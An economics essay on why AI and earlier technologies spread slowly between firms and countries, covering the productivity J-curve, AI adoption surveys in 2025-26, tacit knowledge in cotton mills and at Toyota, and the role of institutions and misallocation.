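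In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Machines had to stand near the shafts, so owners built compact factories several storeys high and placed machines according to their need for power. Many of the first owners to electrify bought one big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The large gains came from fitting each machine with its own motor. A firm could then put up a light, single-storey building, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others. But this layout usually required a new building, and few owners wanted to pull down a sound old one. David estimated that the spread of these motors accounted for about half of the speed-up of 5 percentage points a year in manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s.

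A clerk who uses AI to draft emails within an eight-step invoicing process is much like the factory owner who kept the shafts. The company FazeShift rebuilt the whole process around AI, which is closer to building the single-storey factory.

Accountants record much of the cost of reorganising as a running cost, as Sytsma noted, so a firm's measured productivity can dip while it reorganises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that measured productivity then overshoots the true level once this hidden investment pays off. For example, a chair factory might have 100 people making 1,000 chairs a week. For a year, ten of them stop making chairs and redesign the work around a new planning system. The redesign then raises output to 1,100 chairs a week for five years before it becomes obsolete.

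| Per week | Before | Redesign year | Next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs made | 1,000 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Official output per worker | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Redesign work done, or used up, in chairs | 0 | +100 | −20 |
| Corrected output per worker | 10 | 10 | 10.8 |

Official productivity falls by 10 percent and then jumps by 22 percent. In fact the factory was as productive as ever during the redesign, because it was producing something that its accounts left out. The later gain is 8 percent, since each year uses up a fifth of the redesign. (The example ignores interest.)

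Brynjolfsson and co-authors estimate that counting this kind of investment would have put US TFP 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. They infer the size of the hidden investment from how much more the stock market values firms that spend on computers, software and research. If those firms are valuable because they have little competition, the estimate is too high.

But some early losses are real. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used two Census Bureau surveys to measure how American manufacturers used AI in 2017 and 2021. The AI of that period mostly made predictions, such as whether a photographed part was faulty. After controlling for size, other digital technology and many other factors, they found that a plant scoring one standard deviation higher on their index of AI use had 1.33 percent lower TFP. Plants using AI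 also accumulated unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, changes that the accounting quirk in the chair factory would not produce.

McElheran and colleagues also tried to isolate the causal effect of adopting AI by looking only at plants where an outside factor, connected with the AI skills available to the plant, tipped the decision to adopt. The estimated productivity loss was about 44 percent. They do not think this estimate applies to digitally advanced firms that would have adopted anyway. A loss that large would close many factories, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

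Older plants had much of the trouble. About half of their TFP loss was associated with dropping structured management practices of the kind the World Management Survey scores, so these plants seem to have given up working routines before the AI could replace them. Younger plants did better. Among them, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment, while the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5 percent. These gains are overstated because they include only businesses that survived, and the data end in 2022, too early to show when the average adopter came out ahead.

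The startups that found more uses for AI within ten weeks fit the same pattern, because they had few old routines to lose. At an established firm, a trial lasting a few months may measure mainly the disruption from changing old routines.

### Leading firms and the rest

If the best firms adopt new technologies first and learn fastest, their productivity lead over other firms should grow, and it has. The OECD paper *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2016) compared the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry with all the others across 24 rich countries. Between 2001 and 2013, labour productivity in manufacturing grew by 2.8 percent a year at the leading firms and 0.6 percent at the others. In services it grew by 3.6 and 0.4 percent. Over the twelve years, the ratio of the leading firms' productivity to that of the others rose by about 30 percent in manufacturing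 and 46 percent in services.

The frontier group changes from year to year, so these are not the growth rates of a fixed set of firms. Higher prices could explain part of the gap, but the gap also widened in productivity measures that adjust for capital and for firms' power to raise prices. Andrews and co-authors think new methods have been spreading more slowly from the leaders, and they found that the gap widened more in service industries where governments had done less to open markets to competition.

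AI could widen or narrow the gap. It often helps weaker workers more than stronger ones. The World Bank's World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a navigation system for taxi drivers that narrowed the productivity gap between low- and high-skill drivers by 14 percent. But a tool can only narrow gaps between firms if the weaker firms use it. The same report says that in China AI raised productivity most in large firms and those that already had high total factor productivity, and the Kenyan trial found a similar split.

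For countries, Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, an OECD paper, split the gain from AI into three parts:

gain = gain per task × share of tasks AI can do × share of those tasks where people use it

Because the parts multiply, modest differences in each can produce a very large difference in the total gain. Suppose AI makes a task 30 percent more productive everywhere. In a rich country, it can do 40 percent of the work and people use it for 40 percent of that, so the gain is 4.8 percent. In a poor country, it can do 20 percent of the work and people use it for 5 percent of that, so the gain is 0.3 percent.

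Chaar and colleagues conclude that poor countries are likely to gain less from AI because they have fewer office jobs and many of their people lack electricity, internet access or basic literacy. In related OECD projections, AI adds as little as 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points to annual growth in countries without the right skills and infrastructure, or at most 3 percent over ten years. Poor countries have skipped stages of technology before, but more in communications than in factory automation. Their young workforces may also adopt AI faster.

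The World Bank's 2026 survey of formal firms with at least five workers gives a less bleak picture of first use. About 20 percent of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had recently used an AI chatbot for business, compared with 34 percent in the United States. Even among Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand, 21 percent used AI in some form. The relative gap was larger for AI agents and automated processes, which 10 percent of firms in the six countries used, compared with 24 percent in the United States. Among firms with 20 or more workers, the poorer countries trailed the United States by 6 percentage points on basic digital tools and by 24 points on AI adoption. They trailed by 48 points out of 100 on an index of how advanced a firm's AI use was. This fits the familiar pattern in which a technology arrives quickly but is used lightly.

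Poor countries have less work that AI can do, because more of their people farm, build or sell in markets, but this seems to explain only part of the gap in use. The World Bank calculates that in April 2025 an internet user in a high-income country was 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, while the share of jobs suited to AI was only three times as high. If use rose in proportion to suitable jobs, a factor of 12 would remain unexplained. The 36 is rough. It may be too high because it counts internet addresses, and people in rich countries often have several. But it also leaves out people with no internet connection, who are much more common in poor countries, so the gap across whole populations could be larger.

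Within the six developing countries, firms with above-median management practices were 17 percentage points more likely to use AI. Exporters, innovators and more productive firms also used it more. Firms that had not adopted AI mostly cited a lack of knowledge and high costs. AI use was therefore most likely among firms that were already ahead, though the survey cannot show whether good management leads firms to adopt AI or is only correlated with it.

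### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, puts the share at roughly 17 percent in March 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists Bureau readings of about 19 percent for that month, and 17 percent is closer to the figure for the previous November. The share then rose to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October and 25.0 percent in the two weeks to 1 November.

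Changes to the survey question make the series harder to compare over time. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about any business function, which raised the numbers at once. In October 2026, after a presidential order, it began asking about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Reported adoption barely moved after this change, so the new wording seems to have confused few people.

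Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that 22 percent expected to be using it within six months. From late June to late July, the measured share was 21.5 to 21.8 percent.

Other surveys give much higher figures, mostly because they count different firms. In the Census data, Willison found that about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 23 percent of those with one to four. Weighting firms by employment raised the 18 percent to 32 percent. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 percent of firms used AI in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The consulting firm McKinsey reported 88 percent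 from a sample that leans towards large corporations. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026, but its data come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card provider, and may not be typical.

Firms were much more likely to report using AI than to report any effect from it. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. More than two-thirds of them used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Executives may not notice small gains, and some studies of company accounts do find them. The World Bank cites a study of 12,000 European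 firms in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average.

Official statistics are consistent with a modest effect of AI on productivity. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1 percent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the Second World War and above the roughly 1.5 percent a year of 2007 to 2019. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports. Quarterly figures vary too much to show a trend. The World Bank also cites an estimate that AI had raised American productivity 2.2 percent above a January 2020 forecast, but a forecast made just before the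 pandemic could be wrong for many reasons besides AI.

### Fast uptake and slow diffusion

People have taken up AI faster than their employers have. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares two surveys from late 2025, in which about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work but only about 18 percent of firms reported using any AI. Part of the difference is that big firms employ more people, and some workers probably use AI without their employer knowing. *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (USAFacts, 2026) reports that over half of American adults lived in a household where someone had used AI in the two months before June 2025.

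Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that figures like these are a poor guide to how soon AI will transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. AI methods can improve very quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect changes in how people work to take decades because they depend on training, regulation and reorganisation. In high-stakes work such as medicine, they expect caution about errors to slow adoption further. They point out that although 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

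In effect, they argue that AI has a short adoption lag and a low intensity of use, and later evidence mostly supports this. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup poll from the end of 2025 in which half of American workers had used AI at work but only 13 percent used it daily. However, hours spent with AI are becoming a worse measure of intensity. An AI agent can work all night on a request that took ten minutes to make, so a worker may get much more from AI without spending more time with it.

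AI adoption also looks faster than adoption in David's example. The Census readings rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. On the logistic curve, that is about 0.5 a year, compared with about 0.15 for electric motors between 1899 and 1920. If AI kept to that curve, half of American firms would use it by the end of 2028 and 90 percent by 2033. The comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it should, because the motor figures measure how much of a factory's power was electric, while a firm counts as an AI user if one employee used it once in two weeks. A fair comparison would need a long series on the share of work that firms do with AI, which nobody has.

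New firms could help AI spread faster. The World Bank notes that a business built around AI from the start avoids the cost of reorganising, just as a new factory in 1920 had no shafts to remove. The pace would then depend more on how quickly such firms can take customers from older ones than on how quickly the older ones learn. Slow diffusion limits what a whole economy gains, but a single organisation can still use a better model intensively in its own research or trading while others are working out how to use theirs.

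## Know-how that cannot be written down or moved

Technology also spreads slowly because part of what a leading firm knows is not in any document. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist cannot describe balancing well enough for a beginner to learn it by reading. In a glassworks, tacit knowledge might be an experienced worker's ability to tell from the colour of the melt when to lower the heat.

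The economist Sidney Winter compared copying a rival's methods to baking from a recipe. Someone could in principle write down every movement, but a cook learns faster beside an experienced chef. *What Do Managers Do?* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012), a review of why similar firms perform so differently, cites Winter along with studies in which know-how seems to move between firms when key people change jobs.

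Tacit knowledge is only one of the obstacles in their review. Managers may not realise they are behind, like the Colombian managers who overrated their own firms, or they may have no incentive to catch up. Some want to catch up but cannot work out what the leader is doing, and this is where tacit knowledge matters. Others know what to do and try hard, but cannot get their organisation to do it. An AI that could extract know-how from experts would mainly help managers who cannot work out what the leader is doing.

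### The same machines in Lancashire and Bombay

*Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark 1987) compares cotton mills in about 20 countries and regions around 1910. Outside North America, most mills bought their machines from the same British makers, with the same manuals. The first Indian mills copied British ones down to the stones under the machines, and in 1895 nearly half of Bombay's mill managers were British.

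Clark compared spinning mills with weaving mills by converting spindles into the number of looms that would have needed the same number of workers in Britain. On this measure, a worker tended the equivalent of 2.97 looms in New England, 2.04 in Britain, 0.50 in India and 0.46 in Greece. Automatic looms, which few mills outside North America used, inflate the American figure but do not affect the 4-to-1 gap between Britain and India.

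Clark ruled out several explanations. Low wages do not explain the extra workers, because adding workers to a machine pays only if it then produces more, and in 1910 it generally did not. Inexperience would explain only 8 percent of the gap between New England and Chinese workers, even if the typical New England worker had 15 years of practice and the typical Chinese worker 18 months. Lack of ability does not explain the gap either, since more than a quarter of the workers in the northern American mills were Polish, Portuguese, Greek or Italian, and mills in those countries needed three to six times as many people per machine as the American ones.

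Clark also considered a version of the tacit knowledge explanation, in which experienced workers pass on shortcuts that no newcomer could invent alone. He rejected it because British managers, many of them former mill hands, could have taught the shortcuts in India. This objection is weak because it assumes that people can explain their own skills. The mills of the American South are better evidence against the explanation. They grew almost as fast as China's and hired farm families who had never seen a factory, yet each worker tended more than five times as much machinery as a Chinese worker.

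In some countries the workers could have tended more machines but refused. Workers at one Bombay mill in the 1920s told a visitor that they were satisfied with their pay, and that tending more machines would be unfair to the many men who could not find work. When managers tried to raise the number of machines per worker in 1928, Bombay's mill workers went on strike. Clark attributes the differences to local culture but could not say what in the culture mattered. The Bombay workers' refusal seems better described as a sensible reaction to unemployment.

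The workplace explains even more of the gap between countries in Clark's figures than in modern migration studies. Japanese mill workers in Japan were about a quarter as efficient as English ones in England, but Japanese immigrants in American industry earned 93 percent as much as English immigrants of the same age. Differences between the workers themselves therefore explain almost none of the gap, whereas Hendricks and Schoellman attributed about 60 percent of the income gap to human capital. Mill work needed hardly any schooling, which may explain much of the difference between the two estimates.

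The Bombay managers already knew that each worker could tend more spindles. Better analysis would have helped them only if it had led to a deal that the workers would accept.

### Why General Motors could not copy Toyota

Car makers had strong reasons to copy Toyota and plenty of information about it. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, count more than 300 books on the company. Yet General Motors (GM) took more than 20 years to adopt Toyota's methods, according to Helper and Henderson (2014), and GM's share of the American market fell from 46 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 2009. In 1986, after adjusting for differences in the tasks, a GM plant in Massachusetts needed 31 hours of work to assemble a car, while a Toyota plant in Japan needed 16. The GM cars had almost three times as many assembly defects.

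GM even had its own Toyota-style plant to study. In 1984 the two companies reopened a closed GM factory in Fremont, California, as a joint venture called NUMMI. Under GM it had been one of the company's least productive factories, and unexcused absences often exceeded 20 percent. Toyota rehired the union's leaders, and 99 percent of the assembly workers it hired had worked there under GM. NUMMI went on to match the productivity and quality of Toyota's plants in Japan, so it is hard to blame GM's troubles on its workers or on American culture.

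GM didn't lack money either, since it spent over $45 billion on acquisitions and automation between 1980 and 1985, more than Toyota and Honda were then worth together. But it copied the system in pieces. Managers at its plant in Van Nuys, California, introduced some of NUMMI's practices and got much less improvement, and GM soon closed the plant. The practices may work only when adopted together. In research on 36 steel-finishing lines, which Gibbons and Henderson describe, lines with a full set of modern practices, including teamwork, training and job security, were 6.7 percent more productive than traditional ones, but individual practices had no clear effect.

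Other parts of the system depended on trust. Every worker on a Toyota line can pull the andon cord, a rope that calls a supervisor and may stop the whole line if the problem is not solved quickly. No rule book can list every problem worth stopping for. Workers have to believe that nobody will punish them for an honest mistake, and supervisors that nobody will pull the cord to get a rest. Economists call such an understanding a relational contract. No court could enforce it, so each side keeps its word only if that pays in the long run. Gibbons and Henderson write the condition as

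r < (C − P) / (D − C)

C is what a manager gains each year from co-operation, D is the gain in the year the manager breaks the promise, and P is the gain in each later year, after the workers stop co-operating. The discount rate r is higher for people who care less about the future or expect the relationship to end soon. Suppose a plant earns $10 million a year while workers suggest improvements. It could earn $30 million one year by using the suggestions to cut jobs, but would then earn only $6 million a year. The right-hand side is 4/20, or 0.2, so a manager with a discount rate of 10 percent keeps the promise, while one who expects to change jobs next year probably breaks it.

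GM's workers had good reason to expect broken promises. In 1984 the company proposed a contract with more teamwork, and then a leaked memo suggested it planned to use the contract to cut staff. In 1991 a chief executive who had championed the new methods announced 21 plant closures and 74,000 job cuts. Some GM plants installed andon cords, but managers shouted at workers who pulled them. NUMMI had promised not to lay people off, and when it ran below 65 percent of capacity in 1987 and 1988, it sent workers to training courses instead.

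Gibbons and Henderson distinguish making a promise believable from making it clear. At a GM parts plant in New Jersey, managers asked for suggestions and workers sent in many, but nobody had the job of replying. Whether the managers were insincere or disorganised, the workers felt betrayed and went back to their old ways. An AI could easily have read and answered the suggestions. It could also have explained Toyota's system to any manager who asked, but that would not have made GM's promises believable.

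The Toyota evidence comes from case histories, and Helper and Henderson also blame GM's early refusal to take Japanese competition seriously. Still, NUMMI shows that hard-to-copy know-how can move when the people who have it come too. Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins, also found a way to spread know-how to hospitals. He combined a checklist of five well-known steps for inserting a catheter into a large vein with infection figures for staff and a programme to improve teamwork. According to Gibbons and Henderson, 108 intensive care units in Michigan used the package, and average infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per thousand catheter-days within 18 months. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

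### Methods designed for somewhere else

Even know-how that moves easily may not suit the place where it arrives. In *Inappropriate Technology*, Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry argue that researchers in rich countries tend to design seeds and chemicals for their own crops and pests. For instance, maize bred to resist the corn rootworm, a major American pest, doesn't protect a Kenyan farmer's maize from stalk borers. The Kenyan farm will then have lower TFP than an American one even if both buy the most advanced seed.

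Moscona, Nunn and Robinson (2026), in *Searching for Fish in Trees (緣木求魚)?*, extend the point from pests to societies. They distinguish the usual targets of development policy, such as schooling, health and credit, from values, social norms, identity and the way a society is organised. They argue that trying to change a society's norms often backfires, and that many of the most successful policies of recent decades worked within local customs. This is hard to test fairly, because people may notice that a policy fitted local customs only after it has succeeded.

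AI could make the mismatch worse, because a model that learned mostly from rich countries' writing will tend to give advice that suits those countries. That is why the researchers in the Kenyan trial had to tell GPT-4 to suggest relatives and savings groups as sources of money. But AI could also reduce the mismatch by making local design cheaper. A seed company may be unwilling to pay scientists to work on a pest that affects only poor farmers, but might do it if AI did much of the analysis. Testing the seeds would still take several growing seasons.

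### What AI can learn from records

A model trained on text has not learned what nobody wrote down. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, looked for signs that this limits businesses. They work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and classified a million requests that customers' software sent to Claude in August 2025. For each type of task, they compared the average length of the material customers supplied with the average length of Claude's answers, which they treat as a rough measure of complexity.

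On average, tasks with 1 percent more input had only 0.38 percent more output. Customers pay for the text they send, so they have a reason to send no more than the task needs. If the relationship were exact, a task with twice the output would require about 6.2 times the input (2^(1/0.38)). Tasks vary a lot around the average, so the true multiple is lower.

Appel and colleagues conclude that access to information may limit complex uses of AI more than the model's ability does. Claude can rewrite part of a program because the code is all in one place. To plan how to win over an important customer, it would need to know what the sales staff have learned about that customer but never recorded.

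The sales example is more convincing than the 0.38 figure, which does not measure tacit knowledge, because everything in the sample was already digital. The figure also combines different kinds of work. Summarising a contract, for example, takes a long input and a short output however good the model is. Appel and colleagues add that some models perform worse on long inputs. Newer AI agents can search a company's files and question its staff, which helps with anything people can put into words.

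Noah Smith, an economist, argues on the blog Noahpinion (2026) that AI could also acquire know-how that people cannot put into words. One example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith thinks nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method, because it consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. Otherwise, he argues, China would have stolen the plans or hired people who could explain them. That inference is weak, because so few customers need such mirrors that a rival with full instructions might still not find it worth building a factory.

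Smith's other example is the refining of rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from one another. Chinese refiners have spent four decades learning to do this cheaply. Smith suggests that American refiners could put sensors in their plants and have workers wear recording glasses and gloves. AI would use the data to look for small improvements, the plant would try them, and the results would guide the next round. He expects lagging firms to catch up much faster this way, and thinks their progress would depend less on the AI's raw intelligence than on its ability to process a lot of data quickly.

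But recordings of an American plant contain American methods, not the Chinese tricks. The AI would have to rediscover those by experiment, and each experiment takes as long as the chemistry does. Twenty settings that can each be high or low give 2^20, or about a million, combinations, far more than any plant could try. The gain therefore depends on choosing which few hundred to test, and intelligence probably matters more for that choice than Smith allows. His proposal is also a thought experiment, with no results from a plant.

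Customer support provides evidence that software can pick up unwritten skill. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support agents, of whom about 1,600 received an AI assistant trained on past customer chats. Agents with the assistant solved about 14 percent more problems an hour. Beginners gained the most and the best agents very little, apparently because the assistant passed on the best agents' way of handling customers. The chats had recorded this skill, which no manual contained, whereas a glass polisher's touch goes unrecorded unless someone installs sensors.

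### Who would gain from the recordings

If AI can capture tacit knowledge, firms that rely on it could lose their lead. Smith expects this to make markets more competitive but notes that it could also weaken the incentive to innovate. The leaders can make recordings too, though, and theirs would contain the better methods. Zeiss could use them to train new staff or open a second factory without waiting years for people to learn the work. That would help it grow. The well-run Indian mills struggled to expand because each new plant needed a trusted relative to run it.

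Recording know-how also makes it easier to steal. If Smith is right that Zeiss is safe because nobody can write its method down, a file that let an AI reproduce the method would end that safety. Some leading firms may therefore prefer not to record much. Unless contracts prevent it, an outside AI company that receives recordings from many competitors could also combine their know-how and end up with more of it than any of them.

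Workers may not co-operate either. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, pays workers for each piece they produce but can lower the rate when the method changes. Gibbons and Henderson point out that a worker who finds a faster method has a reason to hide it, and that the company depends on workers trusting it to treat them fairly. A camera would make hiding harder, but someone who expects to lose their job because of the recording can work slowly while it is running.

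## Institutions and the misallocation of capital and labour

Olson (1996), in *Big Bills Left on the Sidewalk*, argued that poor countries are poor because of their policies and institutions, meaning the laws, courts, property rights and political arrangements under which people work. If the cause were a lack of knowledge or able people, he reasoned, they would have closed most of the gap by borrowing methods from rich countries. He thought that poor countries forgo hundreds of billions of dollars every year, perhaps trillions.

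### Ruling out the other causes

For each input to production, Olson asked whether a shortage could explain why the richest countries had more than 20 times the income per head of the poorest.

Foreign knowledge was cheap for South Korea, which used it to grow very fast in the 1970s. Between 1973 and 1979, the country's royalties and similar payments were often less than a thousandth of national output. Even with all the profits of foreign investors added, the total was under 1.5 percent of the growth in output. Olson notes that these figures leave out the price of ideas built into imported machines. A method can also be hard to use even when its price is low, as General Motors found with Toyota's methods.

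Land did not explain much either. If poor countries had too many people for their land, emigration should have enriched those who stayed. Ireland's population fell from 5.4 million in 1821 to 3.5 million in 1986 while Great Britain's almost quadrupled, but Irish incomes were still only about five-eighths of British ones. (Ireland caught up later, after it became a base for foreign companies, which fits Olson's view better than a theory about land.)

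For capital, Olson used a calculation by the economist Robert Lucas. If Indian and American workers were equally skilled and both countries used the same technology efficiently, an extra dollar of machinery should earn 58 times as much in India as in the United States. Investors should then have been moving large sums into India, but they were not. Olson inferred that bad policies and institutions either kept capital from earning the high returns its scarcity implied or frightened investors away.

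Olson's evidence on skill came from migrants. In the United States, salaried Haitians earned about half as much as salaried West Germans, while Haiti's income per head was about a tenth of West Germany's. Giving Haitians West German skills would therefore double Haiti's income, but only to a fifth of the West German level.

In logarithms, a factor of 2 is 30 percent of a factor of 10, half the share that Hendricks and Schoellman attribute to human capital. Their before-and-after comparison is more reliable than Olson's, because his is valid only if Haitian migrants are as typical of their country as German migrants are of theirs. Olson was right that skills leave a lot unexplained, but he probably overstated how much.

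This argument also attributes to institutions the effects of anything Olson left out, such as management or light use of new technology. Olson could reply that these depend on institutions too, since owners have little reason to invest in running a firm well if it cannot grow. For example, the Indian mill owners would not delegate because they feared theft.

The growth miracles are stronger evidence. Leaving out oil exporters, the fastest-growing countries of the 1970s were Botswana, Malta, Singapore and South Korea, which grew on average 6.9 percentage points a year faster than the United States. In the 1870s, the four fastest growers in continental Europe grew only 0.3 points a year faster than Britain. As the leaders pull further ahead, a follower has more to gain by copying them. Most poor countries had this opportunity and did not take it, so Olson infers that the few that did had adopted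 better policies. But the paper does not measure those policies, and some fast growers are lucky, such as Botswana, which had found diamonds. The miracles show that a poor country can multiply its output within a generation using knowledge that already exists.

### Evidence that institutions cause income gaps

Rich countries tend to have honest courts and secure property, but they can also afford them. To tell cause from effect, researchers need places whose institutions differ for reasons unrelated to income.

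Korea is the clearest evidence that institutions can ruin a country. North and South shared a language, a culture and a government until 1945, when the North had most of the heavy industry. The North then adopted central planning and collective ownership, while the South kept private property and markets. South Korea's central bank now estimates income per head in the North at roughly a thirtieth of the South's. The comparison is less useful for predicting how much a poor market economy would gain from somewhat better courts.

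In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), which helped win them the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson use colonial death rates to estimate how institutions affect income across countries. Where Europeans could survive in the colonies, as in Australia, they settled and demanded the legal protections they had at home. Where disease killed them, as in the Congo, colonial powers set up regimes that extracted resources and gave little protection to private property. These institutions outlasted independence, so death rates among European soldiers, sailors and bishops centuries ago should predict a country's institutions today. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that those death rates do not affect its income in any other way.

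Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) measured institutions with an index of the risk that a government will seize private investments. Death rates among early European settlers explained more than a quarter of the variation in this index. The authors then estimated how income varies with only the part of the index that the death rates predict, which removes the effect of wealth on institutions. Chile was 11 times as rich as Nigeria, and the result implies that giving Nigeria Chile's institutions could raise its income as much as sevenfold in the long run. In a 2000 draft of the paper, they attributed about three-quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions.

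One objection is that the diseases that killed settlers may still keep these countries poor. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that malaria and yellow fever mainly killed newcomers. In Bengal and Madras, 11 to 13 of every thousand local soldiers died each year, compared with 70 to 170 of every thousand British soldiers. These figures support this for adults, but malaria also kills children and weakens survivors.

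In a comment published under the same title, Albouy (2012) disputed the death rates. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their own borders, and Acemoglu and colleagues gave the others rates from places they thought similar. Angola and Uganda, for example, got a rate from a French campaign in Mali. Mali's own rate was 2,940 deaths a year per thousand soldiers, because an epidemic had killed about half of one force within two months and the calculation scaled that up to a full year. Some rates came from soldiers in barracks and others from soldiers on campaign, who die of disease far more often. The campaign rates were more common for countries that are now poor. When Albouy dropped the assigned rates and adjusted for the difference between barracks and campaign rates, the link between death rates and institutions virtually disappeared.

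Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, agree that the highest mortality rates are unreliable and cap them at 250 per thousand, a ceiling suggested by a nineteenth-century expert. They report that with the cap, the results hold even for the 28 countries with their own rates. They also object that dropping nearly 60 percent of the sample is arbitrary and that Albouy's results depend heavily on Gambia. The cap is a sensible response to the epidemics, but a result that depends on how researchers treat Gambia or a few epidemics cannot support a precise figure such as three-quarters.

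Edward Glaeser and three co-authors raised a different problem in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004). Settlers brought their education as well as their laws, so settlers' death rates might predict income through their effect on schooling. According to Truth on the Market's *And the 2024 Economics Nobel Goes to…* (2024), the paper found that these death rates were more closely related to human capital than to institutions. It also found that the usual measures of institutions change too much from year to year to capture anything lasting. Many poor countries, it pointed out, including South Korea, began to grow under dictators who chose good policies, and became democracies later.

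Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson (2014), in *Institutions, Human Capital and Development*, replied that the early colonists of Peru and Mexico seem to have been better educated than those of the future United States, and that North Americans got ahead in schooling later because their institutions supported schools for everyone. They also tried to separate the effects of schooling and institutions by using the number of Protestant missionaries in the early twentieth century to predict schooling, since missionaries founded schools so that people could read the Bible. In a simple comparison of countries, an extra year of average schooling is associated with 25 to 35 percent higher income. Once they control for institutions, the figure falls to 6 to 10 percent, about what a year of schooling adds to one person's pay. The effect of institutions stays large.

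The drop is a good reason to doubt the very high national returns to schooling. It does not show how much institutions matter, because missionaries also tended to go where institutions were already better, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge. Institutions probably account for a large share of the gap between rich and poor countries, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that share.

### Capital and labour in the wrong firms

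A bad institution may lower output by keeping workers and machines in the wrong firms, which economists call misallocation. Comparing countries does not show how a bad institution lowers output. Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, used data on individual plants to measure the loss from misallocation.

Suppose two mills make the same cloth, which sells for $1 a metre. They share 100 units of input, each a fixed bundle of labour and capital. With x units of input, the weaker mill makes 10√x metres and the better mill makes 20√x. Output rises only with the square root of inputs because both mills get harder to run as they grow. The weaker mill gets most of the loans because its owner has a friend at the state bank.

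| | Weaker mill | Better mill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with favoured loans | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Metres of cloth | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Revenue per unit of input | $1.25 | $3.33 | |
| Inputs in an efficient economy | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Metres of cloth | 45 | 179 | 224 |
| Revenue per unit of input | $2.24 | $2.24 | |

With favoured loans, a unit of input earns much more in the better mill, so moving units there raises total output until a unit earns the same in both mills. Total output is then 12 percent higher, although neither mill has improved its methods.

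Hsieh and Klenow applied this test to whole industries. They calculated each plant's revenue per unit of combined inputs, which they call revenue productivity. In an efficient economy it would be equal across an industry, because a better plant would expand and cut its price until it earned no more per unit of input than its rivals. High revenue productivity therefore suggests that something, such as a lack of credit, keeps a plant too small. Low revenue productivity suggests that something, such as a subsidy, keeps it too large. If productivity follows a bell curve in logarithms, the loss is

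log(efficient TFP) − log(actual TFP) = (σ / 2) × variance of log(revenue productivity)

where σ measures how easily buyers switch between products. Hsieh and Klenow set it at 3, the low end of most estimates. The 90–10 ratio of revenue productivity was 5.0 in India, 4.9 in China and 3.3 in the United States. For the United States, the formula implies that equalising revenue productivity would raise TFP by about 38 percent. The plant-by-plant calculation gives 43 percent.

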